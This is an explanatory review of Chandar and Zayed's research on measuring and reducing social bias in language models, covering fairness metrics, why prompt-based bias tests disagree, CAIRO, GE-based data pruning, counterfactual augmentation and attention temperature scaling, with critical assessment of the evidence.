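# Sarath Chandar and Abdelrahman Zayed's research on reducing social bias in language models

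## How the papers measure bias, and why the measures disagree

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they pick up some of its stereotypes. A filter for abusive comments may classify the same sentence differently when "he" is changed to "she". A text generator may produce hostile text more often when a prompt mentions one religion than when it mentions another. Researchers use the term "social bias" for a systematic difference in how a model treats text about different social groups when the group should not matter. Some researchers build tests for this bias and others build remedies, and the evidence that a remedy works depends on the quality of the test used to evaluate it.

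Sarath Chandar leads a machine learning laboratory at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and Polytechnique Montréal. Chandar Lab's *Publications by Abdelrahman Zayed* lists Zayed as a doctoral student there from October 2020. The two wrote four papers on social bias with various co-authors, with Zayed as first author and Chandar last, as senior author. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (November 2022), by Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues, is about choosing which training examples to keep. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues wrote the other three. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (May 2023) is about rescaling a model's attention after training, and *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (December 2023) is about removing parts of the attention mechanism. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (June 2024) is about the tests used to measure bias.

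### Classifiers that flag abusive text

The papers on training examples and on attention deal mainly with classifiers. Zayed and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are small by today's standards, to detect sexist tweets and toxic comments. A comment counts as toxic if it would lead a person to leave a discussion. They measure classifier quality by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. If most of the test sentences refer to men, a model can do badly on the sentences about women and still score well overall, so a good score on ordinary test data doesn't rule out bias.

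For bias they therefore use a synthetic collection called the Identity Phrase Templates Test Set, or IPTTS, which they credit to Dixon and colleagues (2018). Because the sentences come from templates, a researcher can swap the gender words and leave the rest alone. The main score is demographic parity (DP):

DP = 1 − |P(flagged, original gender words) − P(flagged, swapped gender words)|

Suppose the classifier flags 120 of 1,000 template sentences with male words, and 150 of the same sentences with female words. Then DP = 1 − |0.12 − 0.15| = 0.97, on a scale from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest). The score is close to the maximum even though the classifier flags a quarter more sentences about women than about men.

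DP compares two averages, so opposite errors cancel. Suppose the classifier flags 100 sentences only in their male version and another 100 only in their female version. Gender alone has changed its output on 200 sentences, yet DP is exactly 1. If half the originals are male and half are female, the swap just trades one half's gender for the other's, so a classifier that flags women more often throughout could also score 1. The formula therefore works only if the originals contain more of one gender than the other, as they do in the example. A classifier that flags nothing also gets a perfect DP, which is why the papers report AUC as well.

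DP also ignores whether a sentence really is toxic. Equality of opportunity (EqOpp1) makes the same before-and-after comparison among the truly toxic sentences only. EqOpp0 makes it among the harmless ones, and equality of odds is the mean of the two:

EqOpp1 = 1 − |P(flagged, original, toxic) − P(flagged, swapped, toxic)|

Equality of odds = (EqOpp1 + EqOpp0) / 2

Say 100 of the 1,000 sentences are toxic, and the classifier catches 80 of them in the male version and 90 in the female version. The other 40 and 60 sentences it flags are false alarms among the 900 harmless ones. EqOpp1 is then 0.90, EqOpp0 about 0.98 and equality of odds about 0.94, while DP is still 0.97. The ten-point gap in detection barely lowers DP because harmless sentences outnumber toxic ones here and so count for more in it.

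For biases other than gender, Zayed and colleagues use the pinned AUC equality difference. This is the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's AUC on the whole dataset and its AUC on sentences about each subgroup, such as Christianity, Judaism or Islam. A lower sum indicates a fairer classifier.

### Models that continue a prompt

A model that writes text has no flags to count. In the pruning paper, Zayed and colleagues instead give the model prompts that mention different groups, let it continue each one, and have a BERT classifier rate the toxicity of the continuation. The toxicity gap is

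bias = average over prompts of Σ |mean toxicity over all subgroups − toxicity for this subgroup|

where the sum runs over the subgroups. In their example, a prompt in which the speaker is a trans father leads to a continuation with toxicity 0.6, and the same prompt with a gay father to one with toxicity 0.8. The mean is 0.7, each continuation lies 0.1 away from it, and the bias is 0.2.

A model that is equally toxic about every group scores 0 on this measure, the best possible value. If a change halves the toxicity of everything the model writes, the score halves too, even though the ratios between groups stay the same. The score also depends on how many subgroups a test has, because the measure adds up their distances. Because it takes the absolute value for each prompt separately, random variation in the output counts as bias even when no group is treated worse overall.

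In their 2024 paper, Zayed and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that toxicity classifiers may themselves be biased. This matters here because the classifier they use is a BERT model, and the two earlier papers tried to fix BERT classifiers that react to gender words. If the classifier gives a higher toxicity rating to any sentence containing the word "gay", part of the measured gap comes from the classifier rather than the model being tested.

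BERT and the text generators are all transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that determine how much each token (a word or a piece of one) draws on the others. Altering attention heads can damage a model, so for generators the papers also report perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts real text, in this case a collection of Wikipedia text called WikiText-2. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity also matters for assessing fairness, because a model that produces only gibberish can appear unbiased simply because its output contains no insults.

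### Three tests and ten models

The prompts are the other half of the measurement, and here the papers differ among themselves. The attention paper uses BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia. The pruning paper uses HolisticBias, a set of 566,000 prompts, because BOLD's contexts differ from group to group: a more toxic continuation may come from the context and have nothing to do with the group. A third set, HONEST, looks for hurtful words in the model's completions. For their 2024 study, Zayed and colleagues used these parts of the three:

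| Test | Gender prompts | Religion prompts | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 3,200, on American actors and actresses | 639, on seven groups | "Some branches of Messianic Judaism believe that" |
| HolisticBias | 51,000, on binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people | 42,000, on nine groups | "I love being Jewish." |
| HONEST | 1,800, on female, male, xenogender, queer and nonqueer people | none | "The genderqueer should work as a" |

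They ran the tests on ten models with between 137 million and 6 billion parameters: GPT-2, two sizes of GPT-Neo, GPT-J, three sizes of OPT and three of Pythia. Each test gives every model a bias score. If two tests measure the same bias, models that score badly on one should score badly on the other, and the correlation between the two sets of scores should be near 1. For gender, HolisticBias and HONEST correlated at 0.30. For religion, HolisticBias and BOLD correlated at 0.18.

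Zayed and colleagues give six reasons why the measures disagree. Three concern the wording and source of the prompts. Models respond differently to different sentence structures, such as active and passive voice, and to different words for the same thing ("the capital of the U.S." and "the capital of America"). The source of the prompts affects how much they overlap with a model's training data. The other three reasons concern the design of the tests. The tests score output differently, with BOLD using toxicity, sentiment and several other proxies, and HONEST using a list of hurtful words. Their prompts also differ in content, and some may elicit a hurtful reply where others do not. Finally, the tests cover different people. BOLD's gender prompts are about actors and actresses, so nobody should expect their results to match those of a test that asks about transgender and non-binary people.

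There is direct evidence for several of these reasons. Paraphrasing BOLD's prompts changed the religion scores substantially, and so did switching the model that wrote the paraphrases. Scoring HONEST's completions for toxicity instead of hurtful words changed the measured gender bias. The argument about content relies on example prompts, and the study does not measure how much each of the six reasons contributes to the disagreement.

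### CAIRO, a search for agreement

Zayed and colleagues call their remedy CAIRO, short for correlated fairness output. They first put the tests on the same toxicity scale. The procedure then has three steps:

1. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral each write five paraphrases of the original prompts, which gives fifteen alternative versions of every test.
2. The program forms combinations of these versions, always with the originals included, and computes the bias of all ten models under each combination.
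3. It compares two tests across every pairing of their combinations and keeps the pairing with the highest correlation.

The gender correlation between HolisticBias and HONEST rose from 0.30 to 0.90, and the religion correlation between HolisticBias and BOLD from 0.18 to 0.98.

CAIRO picks prompts that make the measures agree and then reports that agreement as its result, so a large enough search could produce high agreement by chance. With seven paraphrased versions added to the originals, each test has 6,435 possible combinations, and two tests have about 41 million pairings. The correlation is calculated from only ten points, several of which are the same model in different sizes. Two unrelated lists of ten numbers will have a correlation of 0.90 or more about once in 5,000 tries, and 0.98 or more about once in three million. The combinations overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer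 than 41 million separate tries, and chance may well not explain the whole rise. But the reported p-values (0.0009 and 0.00006) are not corrected for the search. The obvious check would be to choose the prompts on some models and measure the agreement on others, but the appendix doesn't include it.

The averages give a further reason for doubt. The best correlation rose as the combinations got larger, but the average correlation over all combinations of a given size did not. Zayed and colleagues take this as a sign that selection is essential. It could also mean that accidents of wording are not the main reason the tests disagree. If they were, larger sets of paraphrases should even them out and raise the typical correlation without any selection. With all fifteen versions included, there is only one combination, so the best and average correlations are the same.

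CAIRO's search could not make HolisticBias and BOLD agree on gender or race, where the two tests cover different people. If the search could produce agreement without any shared signal, it should have done so there too. The pairs that do agree therefore probably share some signal, though the maximum agreement over so many tries is a poor guide to how strong it is.

The selection also changes which models appear most biased. On religion, BOLD and HolisticBias disagreed about the most biased model before CAIRO and agreed on OPT 1.3B afterwards. Only two models were among the five most biased both before and after. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that correlated tests may still measure the wrong thing, and that someone could use the same search to find prompts that maximise something else, such as toxic output.

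### Later evidence

In a newer and larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found that model rankings on different bias tests often correlate weakly, with many correlations near or below zero. The gender and race versions of one test agreed with each other better than two different tests of gender bias did. They do not take weak correlation as proof that the tests are bad, because bias may have several dimensions, in which case two sound tests can disagree. This possibility casts doubt on CAIRO's premise, since making such tests agree would discard the information each one adds.

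Wording still affects the answers of recent models. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) gave 200 stereotype statements to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the chosen answer changed across five equivalent phrasings of a question in 17.1% of cases. Some of this variation is random, since in a matched comparison answers varied 10.5% of the time across three wordings and 6.3% across three identical calls. The paper proposes spreading an audit across many prompts. An audit that used 200 responses to a single template missed the benchmark-wide bias score by 10.63 percentage points on average, while one that spread them at random over the whole set of prompts missed by 1.86. Random sampling was bound to do well here, because the benchmark-wide score is the average over that whole set. Still, it has an advantage over CAIRO because nobody picks the prompts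 for the results they give.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) object to free paraphrasing like CAIRO's because the paraphrases may not resemble what real users write. They had two language models rewrite prompts in five ways: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, or using African American English. Automatic filters then checked that each rewrite followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They used these prompts to test nine models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that check whether a model relies on stereotypes. Average accuracy barely changed, but the effects varied in direction across types of rewrite and question. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 0.12% overall, but it rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. Switching the voice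 lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. The voice results are uncertain because the filter for voice changes had a precision of only 43% against human annotation, so more than half of the rewrites it accepted were faulty.

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, by Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), which Zayed co-authored without Chandar, compares bias in a model's answers with bias in its "thoughts", the reasoning steps it writes out before answering. Five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered BBQ questions, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled their reasoning as biased or unbiased. Across 11 kinds of bias, the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers stayed below 0.6. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that a model that gives biased answers does not always have biased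 thoughts.

Rajwal and colleagues' measurements are too crude to be strong evidence for that. They counted every wrong answer as biased, including plain mistakes, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Comprehension mistakes and errors by the labelling model would lower the correlation even if biased reasoning and biased answers always occurred together. The correlation was still moderate, between about 0.30 and 0.56, for age, nationality and socio-economic status. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) includes a case study on age that also suggests a link, since DeepSeek models' wrong answers came with more biased reasoning steps than their right ones. Rajwal and colleagues found further evidence in an experiment. When they put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased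 answers, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect.

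## Choosing which training examples to keep

The earliest of the three remedies changes the examples a classifier learns from. In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (AAAI 2023), Zayed and colleagues start from counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and try to get more fairness from fewer examples.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced CDA to break the link between gender and occupation in a model's predictions. For each sentence x with label y in the training set D, CDA adds a copy c(x) with the gender words swapped and the label unchanged:

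augmented data = D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

The copy is called a counterfactual example. If "she is an idiot" and "he is an idiot" are both labeled "toxic", the pronoun no longer helps the classifier predict the label. Lu and colleagues tested CDA on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. They measured how much more strongly a model tied an occupation to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. CDA cut this bias by 66% in one model and slightly raised its F1 score on coreference resolution, from 67.2 to 67.4.

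### What CDA costs

CDA doubles the training set, so each epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about twice as long. Part of the added data is useless for fairness, because CDA adds an identical copy of any sentence without gender words.

Other copies contain mistakes. Lu and colleagues did not swap gender words that referred to a named person, because doing so could turn Queen Elizabeth into a king. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this exception can reinforce a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy keeps the "he", so both versions link men with executives. They therefore swapped first names as well, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that were about as common and as specific to one gender. Words with two meanings remain a problem. In an example from *Model-based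 Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), a dictionary swap turns a Bachelor of Science into a "Spinster of Science".

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also proposed counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which replaces each text with its swapped version with probability one half. This keeps the dataset the same size and avoids an oddity of CDA, which makes almost every word occur an even number of times. But because CDS swaps texts at random, it is as likely to swap a sentence in which gender has no effect on the model as one in which it has a large effect.

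### From the data diet to the GE score

Zayed and colleagues took their selection method from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) ranked training images by the size of the model's error early in training. Their EL2N score is the Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over several training runs. If the correct answer is (1, 0), a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.14 and a prediction of (0.3, 0.7) scores 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, they could drop the lower-scoring half of the training set without losing accuracy.

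A related score, GraNd, measures how much training on an example would change the model's weights. Paul and colleagues reported that it worked even before training. Kirsch's *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (2023) found that GraNd scores from untrained models did no better than random choice, and traced the original result to a software bug that loaded a trained model by mistake. The EL2N result held up, as did the result for GraNd scores calculated after training had begun. The bug doesn't undermine the Healthy Data Diet, which calculates its scores after one epoch.

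Zayed and colleagues replace the correct answer with the model's own output on the counterfactual. Their gender equity (GE) score for a sentence s with counterfactual s′ is

GE(s) = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖

where f gives the classifier's two raw outputs, one per label, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. Suppose the outputs are (0.2, 0.9) for a sentence and (0.5, 0.5) for its counterfactual. The differences are −0.3 and 0.4, so the score is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the second output stands for "toxic", the swap has moved the classifier from a 67% probability of toxicity to 50%.

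"Oh my god When will this show end" scores 0.00 because it has no gender words. A tweet complaining about women drivers scores 0.10 when "women" is changed to "men". A high score means the classifier relies on the gender words in that sentence, so it should learn the most from the sentence's counterfactual, which has the same label.

The GE score is only a rough guide to unfair decisions because it measures how far the outputs move, whether or not the decision changes. It can also be positive when the probabilities stay the same. For example, if a swap raises both raw outputs by 1, the probabilities don't change, but the GE score is 1.41.

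### The recipe

The full method has five steps:

1. Train the classifier for one epoch and compute the GE score of every sentence.
2. Repeat this with five random seeds (different random starting points) and average the scores.
3. Keep a random a% of the original sentences.
4. Add the b% of counterfactuals with the highest GE scores.
5. Train a classifier on the result, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for different values of a and b to find the best pair.

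With 10,000 original sentences, CDA trains on 20,000, while the recipe with a = 50 and b = 30 trains on 8,000 (5,000 originals and 3,000 counterfactuals). Choosing the originals at random also guards against losing a whole subpopulation from the training set, which Paul and colleagues suspected could happen when many examples are pruned based on their error.

### The two experiments

Zayed and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with five seeds on three datasets:

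| Dataset | Size | Sexist or toxic | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 16,907 tweets | 20.29% | 901 | 716 |
| Wikipedia | 159,686 comments | 9.62% | 54,357 | 11,540 |
| Jigsaw | 125,000 comments | 5.98% | 51,134 | 13,937 |

Jigsaw is a sample from a collection of 1.8 million comments. The two larger datasets mention men more often than women, with nearly five male pronouns for every female one in the Wikipedia dataset.

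The first experiment compared GE with other ways of ranking the counterfactuals. The researchers trained the classifier on all the originals plus a growing share of the counterfactuals, ranked by GE, by EL2N, by GraNd, by how often the model forgot an example during training, or at random. Demographic parity (DP), the before-and-after comparison on template sentences, generally rose fastest with the GE ranking. The exception was RoBERTa on Wikipedia, where EL2N and GraNd did about as well. Zayed and colleagues attribute this to the error-based scores and GE picking more of the same examples on Wikipedia than on the other two datasets. AUC, the measure of classifier quality, often fell as DP rose.

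The second experiment tested the whole recipe, with a at 30, 40 or 50 and b from 0 to 50 in steps of 10. For each way of ranking the examples, Zayed and colleagues reported the pair of values that improved DP the most while losing no more than 3% of AUC against the untreated model. The recipe's ranking, which they call "healthy random", beat both CDA and CDS on DP, equality of opportunity and equality of odds, for both models and all three datasets. It used between 20% and 45% as many examples as CDA. BERT on Wikipedia used the smallest share, with 30% of the originals and 10% of the counterfactuals. The reverse ranking, which kept the counterfactuals with the lowest scores, gave the worst fairness.

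The contrast between the healthy and reverse rankings is the best evidence for the GE score. Both kept randomly chosen originals and used the same search for a and b, so they differ mainly in which counterfactuals they kept.

### How far to trust the win over CDA

The comparison with CDA and CDS is less even. Each ranking was tuned over 18 combinations of a and b, while CDA and CDS had one fixed setting each. The appendix lists a and b among the settings chosen on validation data, which is the right procedure for AUC. But the main criterion was DP, which is measured on the template test set, and Zayed and colleagues don't describe a separate validation part of that set. If the same templates were used both to choose the settings and to report the results, the winning combination's lead is partly due to luck. The search also limited the loss in AUC to 3%, so that figure is weak evidence of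 how much quality the method would lose elsewhere.

Two other rankings also did fairly well against CDA and CDS. One chose originals and counterfactuals at random, so some of the advantage over CDA probably doesn't come from the GE score. The other kept the lowest-scoring originals and counterfactuals, and its result fits poorly with the idea that the improvement comes from high-scoring counterfactuals. Perhaps a classifier has less opportunity to learn a stereotype when it trains mostly on sentences where gender hardly matters.

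Zayed and colleagues also believe that some counterfactuals are harmful because they reinforce stereotypes. Their indirect evidence is that classifiers trained on part of the augmented data were fairer than classifiers trained on all of it. They don't identify the harmful examples, and a search over smaller training sets could produce the same result even if no examples were harmful.

The search also takes more training time than the method saves. Over all 18 combinations, the classifier trains on a total of 11.7 times the original dataset. A single run of CDA trains on twice the original dataset, so the search takes nearly six times as much training, not counting the runs that compute the scores. The method saves time only for someone who already knows good values of a and b, or who will retrain the same classifier many times.

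The scores are fairly stable. When Zayed and colleagues selected the top 10% of examples, more than 60% of those chosen using a single seed were also chosen using the five-seed average. When they selected 30% or more, the overlap was above 80%. These figures are slightly inflated because each seed is part of the average it is compared with, but they are far above the 10% and 30% overlap that random selection would give. Scoring after two to five epochs instead of one also left more than 80% of the selection unchanged when they kept 30% or more of the examples.

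GE also cannot distinguish a gender stereotype from a faulty swap. One of the paper's scored examples changes the target of an insult from "Kate" to "Kareem", which changes the apparent ethnicity as well as the gender. The example's score of 0.11 may reflect either change. A garbled phrase like "Spinster of Science" could also change the outputs a lot, and the ranking would then favour it.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) filter for quality instead. They use a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite each counterfactual with more context, then discard those with the highest semantic uncertainty under the smaller model, for example the top 30%. They report less gender bias than with ordinary CDA and no loss in language modelling performance, on five models from BERT to Llama-3.2-1B.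 This kind of filter could run before the GE ranking, since the two detect different faults.

The Healthy Data Diet is narrow in other ways. It treats gender as binary, its data are in English, and its fairness scores come from template sentences much simpler than real comments. Zayed and colleagues name other groups and languages as future work.

### CDA and unlearning in newer models

More recent work at Mila tests CDA on larger language models in decisions about people's work and money. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) compare CDA with their own method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU). Mila lists the paper as published at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in October 2026.

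FACU changes the model before anyone trains it for a particular task. The researchers ask questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and compare the probabilities the model gives to each. Further training then minimises

L = −λ₁ L(unlearn) + λ₂ L(learn) + λ₃ L(gap) + λ₄ L(norm)

The unlearning term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the learning term makes the opposite answer more likely. The gap term penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. The last term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions. The λs set the weight of each term.

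The gap term matters because unlearning can overshoot. Without the term, Gemma-2, which had given the stereotyped answer 81% of the probability, gave practically all of it to the opposite answer. With the term, the average gap between the two answers fell from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma-2, from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi-3, while perplexity barely changed.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from personal records written out as text. For CDA they copied each record with the sex changed and related details adjusted to match. They measured the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, so here 0 is fairest. In one set-up they left the language model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations. The differences on the employment data were:

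| Model | Untreated | FACU alone | CDA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

CDA did little by itself here, but combining it with FACU removed most of the difference. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the language model itself on the same data. With both methods, the difference went from 0.051 to 0.050 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.075 to 0.074 in Phi-3. In Gemma-2 it fell from 0.047 to 0.039, but FACU alone achieved the same reduction. CDA worked better than FACU when they fine-tuned Phi-3 to predict income, reducing the difference from 0.342 to 0.309, compared with 0.331 for FACU.

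Across all comparisons, CDA alone produced a statistically significant improvement on one of three fairness measures (equalised odds, p = 0.008), and the combination did so on all three (p between 0.001 and 0.004). The test is based on how often a method helped, not by how much, so these results are compatible with the very small gains in the fine-tuned models. Arzaghi and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy overall, but on the credit data, which has only 1,000 records, CDA lowered the accuracy of the simple classifiers from about 80% to between 70% and 74%.

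CDA still doubles the training time, from 50 to 100 minutes per epoch of fine-tuning on the employment data. Arzaghi and colleagues added a counterfactual for every record and did not try pruning them. The easiest way to shorten the training set in the Healthy Data Diet is to drop copies of sentences that never mention gender. Every record here states the person's sex, so they could shorten the training set only by using the ranking.

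## Rescaling attention after training

CDA and its variants all require a new round of training. *Should We Attend More or Less?*, which Zayed and colleagues released as a preprint in 2023 and published at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024, presents a method for adjusting an already trained model. The method, entropy-based attention temperature scaling (EAT), multiplies the model's attention scores by a single constant and leaves its learned parameters unchanged. The paper began as a challenge to an earlier claim about the direction in which to adjust attention.

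### The claim that wider attention is fairer

In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) argue that hate speech classifiers are biased because they rely too heavily on single words. Such a classifier may flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree" because of "Muslim" and "woman", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Their method, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), makes each token attend to more of the sentence.

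Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. If a token gives weights a₁, a₂, … to the tokens in the sentence, and the weights add up to 1, its attention entropy is

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum when every token gets the same share. EAR adds this quantity to the training objective:

L = L(classification) − α Σ H(layer)

H(layer) is the average entropy over the tokens in a layer, and α sets how strongly training rewards wide attention.

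With BERT, EAR raised the average AUC on template sentences about each identity term from 71.0% to 80.1% on an English misogyny dataset, and from 69.4% to 74.3% on a set of tweets with various targets. On an Italian dataset it rose from 47.3% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. EAR also needs no list of identity terms. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list that a rival method relies on, that method's score on the English data dropped from 78.1% to 68.6%.

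Zayed and colleagues object that a wider context can also bring in stereotyped words. If a classifier already concentrates on the insult in "she is an idiot", spreading its attention more evenly gives "she" a larger share, when a fair classifier should give it a smaller one. They argue that whether to spread or concentrate attention depends on the model and the data, so they propose trying both.

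### One factor for every attention score

A transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from the other. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. EAT inserts a factor β:

attention weights = softmax(β QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of a key. β = 1 gives the original model. For a token with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the weights are:

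| β | Attention weights | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.09 |

A β below 1 therefore widens attention and a β above 1 narrows it. The same β applies throughout the model, to every input.

For any β above 0, the token with the highest score still gets the highest weight. EAT therefore can't switch a head's highest weight from "she" to "idiot"; it can only make the head's existing distribution of weights sharper or flatter. This makes one of the paper's illustrations harder to interpret. In a Wikipedia comment addressed to someone called Dan, BERT gave its highest attention weight to "Dan", with or without EAR, and to "Wikipedia" after EAT. β can't cause that switch directly, so it must come from later layers, whose inputs have changed, or from combining several heads.

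To choose β, Zayed and colleagues try 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. They keep the value with the highest demographic parity (DP) on validation data, provided that AUC falls by less than 3%. The chosen values were:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.5 (wider) | 4 (narrower) |
| Wikipedia | 0.3 (wider) | 9 (narrower) |
| Jigsaw | 0.4 (wider) | 0.5 (wider) |

Wider attention is fairer in four of the six pairs, including all three with BERT, the only transformer to which Attanasio and colleagues applied EAR. The two exceptions, both with RoBERTa, refute a general rule that wider attention is fairer, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often the rule fails.

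Whether it is better to narrow or widen attention can also depend on the training method. For RoBERTa on Twitter, the best β was 4 after ordinary training but 0.9 after counterfactual data substitution (CDS). For RoBERTa trained with EAR on Wikipedia, the best β was 10, so EAT narrowed the attention that EAR had widened. Zayed and colleagues take this as a sign that widening was the wrong choice there. Since 10 was the highest value they tried, the best value may be higher.

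The 3% limit guards against a useless classifier, but DP can still rise because the model flags fewer sentences. If rescaling lowers all the toxicity scores but keeps their order, fewer sentences cross the threshold and AUC stays the same. In the equality of opportunity results, fairness on toxic sentences followed the same trend as DP, but fairness on harmless ones did not improve on Jigsaw. Zayed and colleagues infer that the bias there lies mainly in how the model treats toxic sentences. Catching fewer toxic sentences could produce a similar pattern, so it would help to know what share of sentences the model flagged before and after rescaling.

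### How EAT compares with other remedies

The strongest rival in the comparison is MABEL, which gives a model extra training before anyone fine-tunes it for a task. He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, use pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, such as "a girl is playing the guitar" and "a girl is playing an instrument". They collected about 134,000 sentences of this kind with gender words and made a gender-swapped copy of each pair. Training then pulls the two sentences of a pair together in the model's internal representation and pushes unrelated sentences apart. A further term penalises any difference between the original pair and the swapped pair:

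L(alignment) = average of (similarity of swapped pair − similarity of original pair)²

The model should relate "girl" and "boy" to the same activities in the same way. The researchers can also add ordinary word prediction to the training so that the model keeps its language ability.

Zayed and colleagues measured the percentage change in DP against the untreated model. A rise of 1.87%, for example, takes a DP of 0.95 to about 0.97. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

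| Dataset and model | EAT | EAR | CDA | CDS | MABEL | MABEL + EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BERT | 1.87 ± 0.86 | −3.30 ± 2.68 | 1.83 ± 0.93 | 1.70 ± 0.74 | 1.05 ± 1.10 | 1.95 ± 1.10 |
| Twitter, RoBERTa | 0.94 ± 0.68 | −0.19 ± 1.03 | 1.96 ± 1.37 | 1.47 ± 1.38 | 2.71 ± 1.40 | 3.55 ± 1.40 |
| Wikipedia, BERT | 2.72 ± 0.73 | −1.46 ± 1.04 | 0.79 ± 1.18 | 1.42 ± 1.45 | 2.72 ± 1.30 | 2.72 ± 0.70 |
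| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | 2.32 ± 0.77 | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 1.12 ± 0.94 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 2.46 ± 1.01 | 2.57 ± 1.01 |
| Jigsaw, BERT | 2.28 ± 0.17 | −0.08 ± 0.49 | 2.22 ± 0.48 | 1.35 ± 0.54 | not run | not run |
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 0.60 ± 0.64 | −0.41 ± 0.93 | 1.24 ± 0.73 | 1.00 ± 0.79 | not run | not run |

EAT beats EAR in all six rows, as the paper claims. The lead is large in four rows, but for RoBERTa on Twitter and Jigsaw it is about one percentage point, roughly EAR's standard deviation.

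Zayed and colleagues read this as evidence that modulating attention is better than always widening it. That can't fully explain the results, because both methods widened attention in BERT. EAT, applied after training, improved DP on every dataset, while EAR, applied during training, made it worse. Either when and how attention is widened also matters, or EAR did worse because its strength α was poorly chosen. Setting α near zero amounts to ordinary training, so a careful search should have avoided a loss as large as the 3.30% on Twitter.

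EAT's results against the other methods are mixed. With BERT, EAT used alone matches or beats them, but its leads of 0.04 points over CDA on Twitter and 0.06 on Jigsaw are far smaller than the variation between runs. With RoBERTa, it trails CDA, CDS and MABEL on Twitter, MABEL on Wikipedia, and CDA and CDS on Jigsaw, where its rise of 0.60% is smaller than its own standard deviation. It leads CDA by more than one standard deviation only on Wikipedia, with both models. The table supports the claim that EAT is competitive with methods that need retraining, but not that it is generally better.

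Combining MABEL with EAT gives the highest mean in three of the four cases tested and ties for the highest in the fourth. On Twitter, the gain over MABEL alone is 0.90 points with BERT and 0.84 with RoBERTa. On Wikipedia, the gains are zero and 0.11, respectively. The combination is worth trying, but all of these differences are within one standard deviation, so it has not been shown to help reliably.

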